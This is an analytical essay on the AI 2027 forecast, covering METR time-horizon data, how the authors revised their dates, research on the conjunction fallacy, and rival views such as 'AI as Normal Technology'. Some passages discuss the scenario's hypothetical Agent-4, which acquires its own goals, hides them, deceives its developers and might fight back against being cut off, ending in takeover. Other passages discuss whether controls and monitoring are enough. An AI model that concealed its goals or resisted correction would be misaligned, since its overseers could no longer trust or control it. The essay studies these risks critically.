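METR's time horizons, which appear in both the grading and the forecasts, have grown quickly. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the 80 per cent horizon rose from 15 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to about four hours for its Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. That is four doublings in a little over a year, faster than the 4.5 months per doubling that Lifland and Jurkovic assumed, though METR revised its set of tasks in between.

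The estimate of a single model's time horizon can be very uncertain. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The uncertainty range extended above 20 hours, which METR attributed to limited test data. The model's 80 per cent horizon was only 27 minutes.

The kind of task matters even more. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons are about 20 times longer than METR's on software tasks where the AI can easily check its own work, and two or three times shorter than METR's on tasks picked at random from inside AI companies.

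Naam thinks the second gap is much larger. He used data that OpenAI and Google have published about their own use of AI to calculate that models succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Horizons estimated from general capability scores were 33 times as long as his figure for OpenAI and 41 times as long as his figure for Google. He put the original *AI 2027* curve at more than 100 times as long.

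Part of this difference comes from the scales, since a company's own specialist may finish a task up to ten times faster than METR's testers. Naam acknowledges this and credits *AI 2027* with allowing for such a gap. His evidence about growth is harder to answer. If real tasks were a fixed number of times harder than METR's, the two horizons would double at the same rate, but OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than either METR's trend or the scenario implied. One possible explanation is that staff give better models harder and vaguer work, which would hide some of the improvement.

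METR has tried to deal with the problem by changing its tests. On 20 November 2026 it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) relays an account of the results from *MIT Technology Review*. METR had added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and it found that some abilities were still growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AI researchers need this kind of judgement, so a long horizon on checkable coding tasks is limited evidence that AI can take over the research.

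### How have the authors' dates moved?

The authors have changed their milestones as well as their dates. In April 2025 they forecast a superhuman coder, which had to be much faster than a company's best engineer. They later replaced it with a somewhat less demanding milestone, the automated coder, which a company has when it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Their latest updates focus on a later milestone, the superhuman AI researcher. A company reaches it, roughly, when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

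| Update | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 (for the intelligence explosion) | 2030 |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | About the end of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

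The dates first moved later. Lifland's median went from 2030 to early 2032, even though the new milestone was slightly easier to reach, mainly because the December 2025 model included a smaller research speedup from early AI tools. On 27 January 2026, the AI Futures Project published a clarification to correct what it called common misunderstandings of how its forecasts had changed.

Within three months, AI Futures Project had reversed most of the delay. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that new models had stayed on the fast trend in METR's data. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Commercial use also supported earlier dates, as Claude Code,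 Anthropic's coding agent, had passed $2.5 billion in annualised revenue nine months after its release.

The change in the required horizon was a matter of judgement, and it shows why a median can move by more than a year in one quarter. If the horizon doubles every four months, cutting the target to a third of its previous length brings the date forward by about six months, even if nothing else changes.

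In August the team's dates for an automated coder moved only slightly earlier. The team had added two other ways of calculating them, one from company revenue and one from how much AI speeds up coding. For the second, Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making coders at the leading companies twice as fast, and that an automated coder would make coding 20 times as fast. He assumed that the extra speed, meaning the multiplier minus 1, would double every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of about May 2028.

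These inputs rely partly on surveys of Anthropic's staff, whose average estimate of their own speed-up had risen from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report in May and thought its staff survey was weak evidence because of the sample size and wording, and because people find such questions hard to answer accurately. The AI Futures Project expected employees to exaggerate, but argued that a constant exaggeration could not explain such rapid growth.

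All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. He also reasoned from the grading exercise that an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 if events continued at 75 per cent of the story's pace, and in early 2028 at 60 per cent. The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it would be from separate teams, because the same few people chose the inputs for every method. In a footnote to the August update, the AI Futures Project concedes that its authors may have been "subconsciously biased" towards their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs.

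The update also specified that, from August, the dates assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Earlier forecasts had not made clear whether they allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down, and the authors had not all assumed the same thing. The new dates are therefore not quite predictions of what will happen, and the difference has mattered more since Anthropic's chief executive called in September for the industry to slow down.

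### Why did the forecast return to 2027?

The largest revision came on 10 November, five days after METR's report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. "Unfortunately, it seems like the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all," Kokotajlo wrote in a statement quoted by Mother Jones (*The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?*, 2026).

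They calculated from METR's figures that AI was making Anthropic's overall progress 1.7 times as fast, and that this put events five months ahead of the scenario. A cruder comparison would put events about two months ahead. That speed-up is a multiplier of roughly 2.4 on the scenario's own scale, and the scenario's multiplier rises from 2 to 3 in January 2027.

Either result is a sharp change from August, when the authors still estimated that the speed-up was well behind the scenario. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, a speed-up of 1.7 by November had less than a 4 per cent chance. The authors looked for the model's mistake but reached no firm conclusion, and meanwhile used several simpler methods to estimate the new date.

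| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
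| Use only runs of the existing model that show a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The methods are not independent, because they rely heavily on data from one company. The last method also still uses a model that had given the present situation a very low probability. The date moved later when the authors also required the runs to show a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026.

The 1.7 figure is uncertain. It is based on METR's estimate that scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, or by about 29 points a year instead of 15. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), reports that METR recalculated that estimate under other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions and got results from 1.1 to 2.9. If the true figure were 1.1, AI could have caused hardly any acceleration. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster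 growth in spending and other inputs appeared to explain much of the acceleration. METR's evidence against one such input, training compute, is among the material that Anthropic removed. According to Mother Jones, one sceptic told readers that the report "is missing too much".

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that the authors had moved their dates in the right direction, but he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. He also asked why they had needed METR's report when Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration for months. The companies have a commercial interest in such claims, so waiting for an outside review was reasonable. But the authors moved their dates by up to three years because of one heavily redacted report, and they could move them back just as quickly.

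### Other forecasters

According to Mother Jones, people who fear an AI takeover still generally agreed in November 2026 that such extreme risks were more likely a few years away than a few months.

Other forecasts often use different definitions, which makes the dates hard to compare. Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, has separate questions on "weakly general AI" and the "first general AI system". The first requires one system that can pass a set of tests, including a conversation test, a school mathematics exam and an old video game. The second has harder tests and also requires a robot to assemble a complicated model car. An AI could automate research without passing the robot test, or pass every test and still be unable to run a research programme, so a date for either milestone can't be used directly as a date for a superhuman AI researcher.

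### Does the record support the takeover chapters?

Kokotajlo writes a detailed path, waits, uses the grades to check whether events are roughly following it, and then adjusts the speed. This works for dates as long as events stay on the path. The multiplier measures how fast events are moving along the path, so a pace of 0.75 would look the same whether the path ended in human extinction or in an ordinary slowdown.

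A correct prediction supports a theory only to the extent that rival theories made it less likely. As an invented example, suppose someone gave a 20 per cent chance to a future like that of *AI 2027*, and thought the scenario's record so far had a 60 per cent chance of occurring if that future was coming and 40 per cent if it was not. The record should raise their estimate from 20 to about 27 per cent. Many people who do not expect AI to take over also expected better coding agents and growing revenue in 2025 and 2026, so those successes do little to show which view is right. They are stronger evidence against the view that progress would stop.

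The acceleration at Anthropic is more informative, because the scenario depends on AI speeding up AI research, and many sceptics doubted that this would happen soon. If the measurement holds up, it supports the first step of the intelligence explosion. For the catastrophe to happen, the speed-up must also continue after people stop directing the research, training must produce an AI with its own goals, the AI must hide them well enough, and a committee under pressure from a rival must keep using it. All these steps come after 2026, in the part of the scenario that its authors considered much less certain.

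## Does a detailed story make a forecast better or worse?

The takeover in *AI 2027* happens only if a long series of other events happens first. Suppose a story has ten steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of happening whether or not the others do. The chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. A reader who takes the steps one at a time will find each of them likely, and may conclude that the ending is likely too.

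| Chance of each step | All of 5 steps | All of 10 steps | All of 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |

The steps of a real story are seldom independent. For example, an AI that has acquired its own goals is more likely to deceive its developers. If the ten steps always happened together, the whole story would have an 80 per cent chance. A forecaster can allow for dependence between steps by estimating each one on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened, which is roughly how Kokotajlo writes. Multiplying those estimates gives the probability of the whole story, whether or not the steps are independent.

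Multiplying the probabilities of a scenario's steps gives the probability of one route, but other routes may lead to the same ending. If an AI took over in 2034 by means other than those Consensus-1 uses in AI 2027, the scenario's warning would still be correct even though its story was wrong. A sceptic who treats the product as the chance of catastrophe leaves out the other routes.

### Why detail can make a story seem likelier

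A story with an added detail cannot be more probable than the same story without it, because every future that fits the longer version also fits the shorter one. People often judge the longer version to be more probable anyway. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) called this mistake the conjunction fallacy in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*.

In one experiment, in July 1982, they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per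 cent for the invasion and suspension together. The second group's estimate was more than three times as high, even though both events had to happen.

Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect would be once its cause had happened. A break in relations would have been quite likely after an invasion, and that raises people's estimate of the chance that both events will happen. They found the same pattern among 245 students, who put the chance of a North American flood drowning more than 1,000 people in 1983 at 2.2 per cent and the chance of a Californian earthquake causing such a flood at 3.1 per cent.

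Nobody in the Istanbul experiment saw both versions, so no individual forecaster gave contradictory estimates. The question about Poland may also have reminded people of a danger that the other group had overlooked. If so, the lower estimate was the mistake, and the extra detail corrected the oversight.

Another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments avoids this problem, because each person compared both statements. They told 115 students about a man picked at random from a health survey and asked whether it was more probable that he had had a heart attack or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. Of the students, 58 per cent wrongly chose the second. When the statement about age concerned a different man, and so no longer helped to explain the heart attack, only 29 per cent of a new group made the error. Much of the effect therefore came from the connection between the two details.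 Scenario writers work hard on such connections. In AI 2027, the theft of Agent-2 explains the American cyberattacks, and the fear of DeepCent explains why the committee keeps using Agent-4. These links make the story more coherent, but they probably also make it seem more likely than it is.

### The effect of imagining an outcome

*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) tested whether imagining an outcome makes people expect it. Before the 1976 American presidential election, 97 students imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than the others did. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for the previous year's college football champions. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would reach a major end-of-season game,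 but the two groups did not differ in the season record they predicted.

Earlier researchers had found that people who explain a hypothetical event come to think it more likely, and had attributed this to the causal connections people make while explaining. Carroll also asked some students to explain the outcome they had imagined, but this had no additional effect. Carroll concluded that people judge an event's likelihood partly by how easily they can picture it. The studies were small, and the lack of an effect on the season record suggests that imagination does not shift every kind of estimate.

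In his book *Expert Political Judgment*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock describes an exercise with some of the political experts whose forecasts he collected for almost 20 years. He asked them whether Canada would break up, which seemed possible because of the movement for Quebec's independence. Their probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to 100 per cent, as they should. He then split the question into many detailed scenarios with different election results, referendum results, economic conditions and levels of hostility. According to Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, the probabilities now added up to 158 per cent on average. Tetlock also divided the experts into "foxes", who draw on many small pieces of knowledge and distrust grand theories, and "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything. Foxes usually made better forecasts, but in this exercise their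 probabilities added up to 209 per cent on average.

Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2006), quotes Tetlock's explanation that such vivid stories make it "increasingly taxing to keep all the other logical possibilities in focus". The exercise raised the experts' probabilities for events that did not happen. It most affected foxes who specialised in the subject, while hedgehogs were partly protected because they tended to dismiss the odd possibilities. Collins reports that even when the experts had to scale their probabilities back to a total of 100 per cent, the foxes' accuracy fell to the level of the hedgehogs'.

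AI scenarios appeal to well-informed, open-minded people, the kind of people the exercise misled most. The same effect may help to explain why several participants in Kokotajlo and Lifland's writing sessions moved their dates for superintelligence earlier after spending a couple of hours imagining it.

Kokotajlo hopes that other people's scenario branches will correct any false certainty, but so far he has had little help. He told Sun in *forecasts vs. fiction* that the team's contest drew about 15 entries, mostly of very low quality. More branches might not be enough anyway. Tetlock's experts considered a full set of branches and came to overestimate the probability of nearly every one. This was visible only because they had to assign each branch a probability, which readers of AI 2027 do not do.

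Some training may help. Collins's *Better forecasting* describes a later forecasting project that spent less than an hour a year teaching some participants to develop scenarios. They learned to question their assumptions, consider best and worst cases, and check that their probabilities added up to 100 per cent.

### What a story can reveal

Kokotajlo defends detail mainly by arguing that it turns up things a forecaster would otherwise miss. The clearest example is one of the team's war games, in which the players had their superhuman AIs design a reliable lie detector. Each government could then question the other's leaders every day about whether anyone was breaking a treaty, which made a treaty much easier to trust. The US President also used the machine to test people's loyalty. Several failed, and a coup and a countercoup followed. A forecaster who only put the chance of a treaty at,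 say, 10 per cent might never have noticed that it could depend on one invention, though the game is not evidence that AIs will build such a machine.

A detailed story also gives critics specific events to dispute, which a bare percentage does not. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain cuts off the memory that the copies of Agent-4 share. A reader, Wei Dai, asked why Agent-4 would not realise that it had been caught, and fight back. The AI Futures Project's post on reactions to the scenario includes Kokotajlo's reply. He thought it was a good objection and had considered it before publication. He kept the scene because Agent-4 might be much better at research than at office politics, or the committee might manage to decide out of its sight. He also suggested that readers could treat the objection as a reason to doubt the slowdown ending, since an Agent-4 that was good at politics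 would get its way, as it does in the race ending.

People can also bet on dated claims. According to the same post, Diego Basch bet the team $100 that no AI would reach the superhuman coder milestone by the end of 2028. Jan Kulveit bet that AI 2027 would prove less accurate than *What 2026 looks like*. He wins $100 if he is right and pays $800 if he is wrong, so the bet makes sense for him only if he thinks there is less than a one-in-nine chance that AI 2027 will prove at least as accurate as the older forecast. The bet will be settled as of April 2028, and Tetlock is one of the possible judges.

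The AI 2027 team soon found that most of the bets people offered depended on whether there would be an intelligence explosion in 2027 or 2028. It asked instead for bets conditional on one happening. The scenario contains hundreds of claims, but a large share depend on that single question, so they provide far fewer separate tests than there are claims.

### Which details does the argument need?

One way to test a detailed forecast is to remove a detail and see whether the ending still follows. *Burdensome Details*, an online essay about the conjunction fallacy, describes a futurist telling a story about an arms race with China and asks how he knows it will be China. The race ending of AI 2027 needs a rival close enough behind that the committee is afraid to stop. In the story that rival is China, but it could be a second American company. The story's failed prediction that China would merge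 its AI research therefore weakens the chapter containing it more than it weakens the argument for the race ending.

Much of the story's politics is illustrative. Vice President Vance wins the 2028 election, and Kokotajlo told Sun that nobody the team consulted knew who would win, so it "just picked the best guess". In an earlier draft, SB 1047, a Californian bill to regulate advanced AI, became law. The actual bill failed, and the published version has no meaningful regulation. The team also suspects that AI will be good at manipulating people, but says its overall forecast would not change if this turned out to be wrong.

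Other claims are essential to the race ending, which follows only if automated research speeds up a great deal, training gives Agent-4 goals of its own, and Agent-4 can hide those goals. A reader deciding whether to believe that ending can focus on these claims and mostly ignore the election.

Authors can abuse this distinction by calling a prediction illustrative after it fails. If they can do this for any detail, the scenario can never be wrong, so they need to say in advance which claims the argument rests on. Within weeks of publication, the team said whether its argument rested on its claims about persuasion, but readers have to work out the status of most other details for themselves.

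### Why the likeliest story runs early

A writer who always chooses the most likely next event will also tend to get the date wrong. The blogger Yitzi wrote an alternative to *AI 2027* in which a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests delay the intelligence explosion into the next decade. *AI 2027*'s follow-up post on reactions to the scenario said that this could happen and explained why the scenario had no such shocks. Suppose a market crash, a war over Taiwan and serious public unrest each have an independent 30 per cent chance of happening. Each one is unlikely, so the most likely story includes none of them, but at least one of them will probably happen.

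If the three are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.7³, or about 34 per cent, so the chance of at least one happening is about 66 per cent.

| Shocks that happen | Probability |
|---|---|
| None | 34.3% |
| Only the market crash | 14.7% |
| Only the Taiwan war | 14.7% |
| Only the unrest | 14.7% |
| Exactly two (6.3% for each pair) | 18.9% |
| All three | 2.7% |

The story without shocks is more than twice as likely as any other in the table, so a writer who has to pick one is right to pick it, but it will still be wrong about two times in three. If each shock delayed AI by a year, the median delay would be one year, but the story would show none. This is one reason the authors' median dates were later than 2027, the year they considered most likely.

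More possible delays make the problem worse. If ten independent delays each have a 20 per cent chance of happening, the chance of avoiding them all is about 11 per cent (0.8¹⁰). A writer could move the dates later to allow for delays, but any particular event chosen to fill the extra time would be unlikely.

The 66 per cent figure is probably too high, because the three shocks are not independent. A war over Taiwan would almost certainly cause a market crash. If all three shocks always happened together, the chance of at least one would be only 30 per cent. Some shocks would also matter less than others. The analyst Azeem Azhar calculated that American tariffs could raise the cost of a leading AI data centre by 15 to 17 per cent or more. The authors replied that the computing power behind the largest models was growing about fourfold a year, so such an increase would probably delay AGI by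 a few months at most.

Surprises can also speed progress up, as the acceleration at Anthropic did, and a story built from likely events leaves those out too. There is still some reason to expect such forecasts to err towards early dates overall, because a complicated project needs many things to go right and any one of many failures can delay it. Tversky and Kahneman warned that people who judge probabilities using scenarios tend to favour an outcome reached through a series of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding. They neglect an equally probable outcome that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as the plan failing.

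### What can a reader infer from a plausible scenario?

Tversky and Kahneman thought that scenarios could usefully stimulate the imagination and establish that an outcome was feasible, but they objected to using them as the main way of estimating probabilities. Tetlock also still sees a use for scenarios, although they made his experts' forecasts worse. In *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?*, Tetlock and Scoblic (2021) argue for combining scenario planning with numerical forecasts because each method has its own strengths.

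Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman, in *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, describe a way of doing this, which RAND developed with the forecasting site Metaculus. Planners write several scenarios, list the forces behind each one, and look for early signs that events are moving towards it. They turn the most informative signs into narrow questions with clear answers, and a crowd of forecasters who did not write the scenarios gives each question a probability. The planners then revise the scenarios using the forecasts, and reconsider their assumptions when a question has a surprising answer. For AI 2027, one such question might be whether any company will report by a given date that AI has tripled the speed of its research.

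Without that second step, how much a scenario should change a reader's mind depends on what the reader already believed. Someone who thought an AI takeover impossible because they couldn't see how it would happen has learned of at least one route with no obvious flaw, and has good reason to raise their estimate. Someone who already had several such routes in mind has learned much less, however gripping the story. Either reader should be able to name the claim that changed their mind, such as the argument that training can reward an AI for merely appearing honest. A reader who feels more worried but can't point to any such claim is probably responding to how easy the story made the ending to picture.

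## How did researchers respond, and what did they offer instead?

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, recommended reading *AI 2027* while cautioning that nobody can see the future. Gary Marcus, whom the AI Futures Project had thanked as a reviewer, rejected the scenario. Many of the detailed responses fell between these two positions. titotal and Newman disputed the calculations behind the dates and the speed of takeoff. Other critics questioned how companies, governments and the public behave in the story. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagreed with the scenario's basic picture of how technology changes the world.

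### Companies, China and the public

Max Harms, an AI safety researcher, mostly liked *AI 2027* but doubted much of its politics. According to the team's round-up of reactions, he thought they had been too quick to assume a single leading American company instead of several close competitors. They replied that most industries have a technological leader, even if it is only a few months ahead, and that a fast intelligence explosion would turn a small lead into a large one. The second point holds only if the explosion is as fast as they expect. A two-month lead equals about eight years of ordinary algorithmic research at Agent-4's multiplier of 50, but only six months at a multiplier of 3.

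Harms also doubted that China would clearly fall behind and then "wake up" to the need to catch up. The host of the YouTube channel AI Explained thought the scenario underrated China's chances of matching or overtaking the United States. Many people agreed with the host, and the authors promised a separate post defending their view. Events so far support Harms's doubt about the "wake up", since the authors now call that chapter more of a miss.

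These two critics disagreed about public opinion. Harms expected people not to take AI seriously even after seeing very advanced models, while the AI Explained host expected more anger than the scenario shows once AIs could hack on their own. The authors told Harms that OpenAI's approval rating was already −24 and would fall further as people lost jobs. But they stood by their forecast that only 4 per cent of Americans would name AI in Gallup's "most important problem" poll in 2027. They argued that AI's most frightening abilities would stay secret and that the poll's results are hard to shift, since only 1 per cent had named climate change the month before.

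### Would investors keep paying?

Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, argued that AI progress would slow itself down as AI became more important. Nimble start-ups would turn into suppliers of corporate services, serving customers would use up chips that could have gone to research, and society would push back. The authors agreed that these effects are real, but they expected the intelligence explosion to take only about a year and to happen out of public view, before AI had spread widely enough to set them off. Leicht had foreseen this answer. He argued that investors and governments are gambling on predictions about AI and will want to see successful products before they commit ever larger sums.

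The authors thought private demonstrations would keep investors paying for a year. They pointed to Safe Superintelligence, a company valued at $30 billion that had never made a product. This is weak evidence, because a company can't spend its valuation, and OpenBrain spends $100 billion on data centres by the end of 2025 in the story. Harms also expected companies to release models as capable as Agent-3, but the authors thought a company with patient investors would be freer to keep such a model to itself.

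A review of *AI 2027* in *Inference Magazine* questioned whether AI companies would have enough money for the research the scenario describes. In the scenario, the leading company has revenue of about $120 billion a year by mid-2027 while still using more than 80 per cent of its computing power for research. At the time, OpenAI expected to reach $125 billion only in 2029. With less revenue, a company could afford fewer experiments, which would slow research, delay automation and further slow revenue growth. This objection has since weakened, because one of the scenario's graders wrote in 2026 that the leading companies' revenue had overtaken the scenario's prediction.

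The reviewer agreed that a superhuman coder could arrive at any time from 2027 to 2035, but expected it to make research between 20 per cent and three times faster, not five times. In the scenario, OpenBrain's 200,000 coders share about 5 million top-end chips for experiments in March 2027, or 25 chips each, and running the coders takes another 1.2 million. The reviewer would bet instead on a laboratory that used the same total to run 33,000 coders, leaving 6 million chips for experiments. The reviewer also found it unrealistic that the Oversight Committee is "jubilant" at the prospect of beating China, since anything that threatened nuclear deterrence would frighten real governments.

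### AI as normal technology

The main rival account is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, the same month as *AI 2027*. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word does not mean trivial. They call AI normal because they expect it to change the economy over decades and think people can stay in control of it without drastic policies or scientific breakthroughs. They present this as the median outcome but give no probabilities.

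They distinguish several stages that people often treat as one. Researchers invent a method, such as the language model, and developers turn it into products. People then decide whether to use them, organisations change how they work, and sometimes the law changes, all before the full benefit appears. Each stage has its own limit on speed, so faster invention does little to speed up the later ones.

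The later stages can be slow because a tool that does well in testing may fail in use. Epic, a medical software company, developed a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it was partly predicting cases that doctors had already identified. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as by predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods.

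Many people can also adopt a technology but use it little. A study found that 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that its use accounted for only between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of working hours. Electricity took nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station to show up in productivity figures. Factory owners gained little from it until they had rebuilt their factories around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers.

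Some limits apply to learning itself. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could not safely let them make millions of mistakes on real roads. New knowledge about medicines or economic policy also requires trials on people, which no society is likely to let AI companies expand without limit. The host of AI Explained expected specialist companies to ration access to their unpublished knowledge, leaving odd weaknesses in otherwise superhuman AIs.

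Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the usual idea of superintelligence. They argue that people have always become more powerful by using tools and that AI is a tool, so an AI should be compared with people who have AI to help them. They make two testable predictions, that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Requiring that people act against their own interests makes the second test strict. In one study, an AI persuaded participants to give up a £20 bonus to charity, but Narayanan and Kapoor think this is weak evidence about dangerous persuasion because people often give to charity anyway.

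If AI is a normal technology, as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue, people can control even advanced systems with familiar engineering methods, such as audits, monitoring, automatic shut-offs, and giving a system only the permissions it needs. They favour policies that build resilience, the ability to absorb shocks of any kind and limit the damage. Examples include early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, and AI tools for the people who defend computer networks. They oppose nonproliferation, or limiting who can have powerful AI, because it concentrates power in a few companies and exposes everyone to the same flaws. They admit that this choice depends on their forecast. Freely available models help with resilience if AI is normal technology, but could release an uncontrollable superintelligence if it is not. They would therefore adopt measures that carry this risk cautiously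 and be ready to change course.

### The AI Futures Project's reply

Scott Alexander replied in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* in July 2025, arguing that Narayanan and Kapoor had looked at the most cautious users, although the most aggressive ones determine how fast AI is adopted. Hospitals buy software slowly, but one study he cited found that 76 per cent of doctors already used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another found that the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year. Most of these users had not waited for an institution to approve a system.

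These figures count users but do not measure how much they rely on AI, which was Narayanan and Kapoor's point about working hours. Alexander answered that time is a poor measure because one short question can matter a great deal. For example, news outlets had reported that the White House might have taken its tariff formula from a chatbot, though the government denied it.

His better argument is that the intelligence explosion needs only a few adopters. In *AI 2027*, the most important are the AI companies, the government and the armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and know how to use their own models, so a hospital's caution doesn't slow them down. METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic supports this part of his case, but it provides little evidence about how quickly AI would then change the rest of the economy.

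Alexander pointed out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some manage passably after ten or twenty hours. He concluded that the two decades spent on self-driving cars reflect how inefficiently today's AIs learn from examples, which could improve. A reader who had taught adults to ride motorcycles doubted this, because beginners steer correctly without understanding how, which suggested that evolution had already supplied some of the skill. If so, the teenager's ten hours are a misleading target for a machine that starts without that skill.

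Alexander accepted ordinary controls as a way to buy time while AIs are close to human level. For AIs well beyond that level, he compared relying on such controls to using standard internet security against a determined intelligence agency. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "speculative" because further research might show that the risk is zero. Alexander objected to the label, noting that many people dismissed a global COVID-19 pandemic for similar reasons in early March 2020. One example chosen with hindsight cannot show how often such warnings come true, but it supports his narrower claim that uncertainty is no reason to act as if a danger were absent. A later forum post, *AI is not normal technology*, makes many of the same points with another year's evidence.

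Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer point by point. In a guide published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they wrote that Alexander had mostly talked past them. For instance, he had argued that there is no reason evolution would have made people as good at forecasting as possible, but their claim had never rested on biology. They think human ability comes largely from tools, so as AI improves, the people it is compared with will improve too. They also doubt that enormous amounts of fast calculation help in forecasting as they do in chess.

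The guide also explains why they don't write a scenario of their own. When the *AI 2027* team asks them what 2027 will look like, they reply that it will look much like 2025. They decline to describe 2035 or 2045, because they think political and institutional choices could lead to radically different futures. They add that Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast was much better on technology than on society. Their reason for declining is reasonable, but the lack of a scenario makes their own view harder to grade. Alexander complained that he could not get them to commit to a timeline.

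### What the two sides agree on

In July 2025 some members of both groups attended a two-day workshop held by CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University. The participants looked for strongly held disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher, then brought the authors together and drafted *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Asterisk published that November.

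Much of the agreement depends on the term "strong AGI", which the joint essay defines as AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and cooperate at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything people can do, faster and more cheaply. Both sides agree that AI will be a normal technology until it reaches strong AGI, and that it would stop being one if strong AGI arrived within the next decade. They also think AIs might outscore human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 and still be unable to book a flight to Paris reliably in 2029.

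The two sides also agree on much of the policy. Both say that nobody has solved alignment, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and give none of them autonomous control over critical systems. They want companies to be open about their safety measures and accept independent audits, and they want governments to have enough expertise to follow what the companies are doing. Both think rapid AI improvement in secret would be dangerous. Their remaining disagreements are about how AI will develop.

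| Question | Authors of *AI 2027* | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| How might strong AGI come about? | Companies automate AI research, and progress then speeds up sharply | Through a long process of learning from the real world, which limits the pace |
| When? | Medians of 2030 (Kokotajlo), 2033 (Larsen) and 2035 (Lifland) | Not soon; people will outperform the best AIs in many jobs for at least 50 years |
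| What do high benchmark scores show? | Some are important evidence that AI research is close to automation | Little about whether an AI can do the job |
| When will AIs stop failing at simple tasks? | Probably within ten years | Probably much later |
| Are controls enough without alignment? | Only for weaker AIs | They will help to manage the effects of AI, and alignment is a useful addition |

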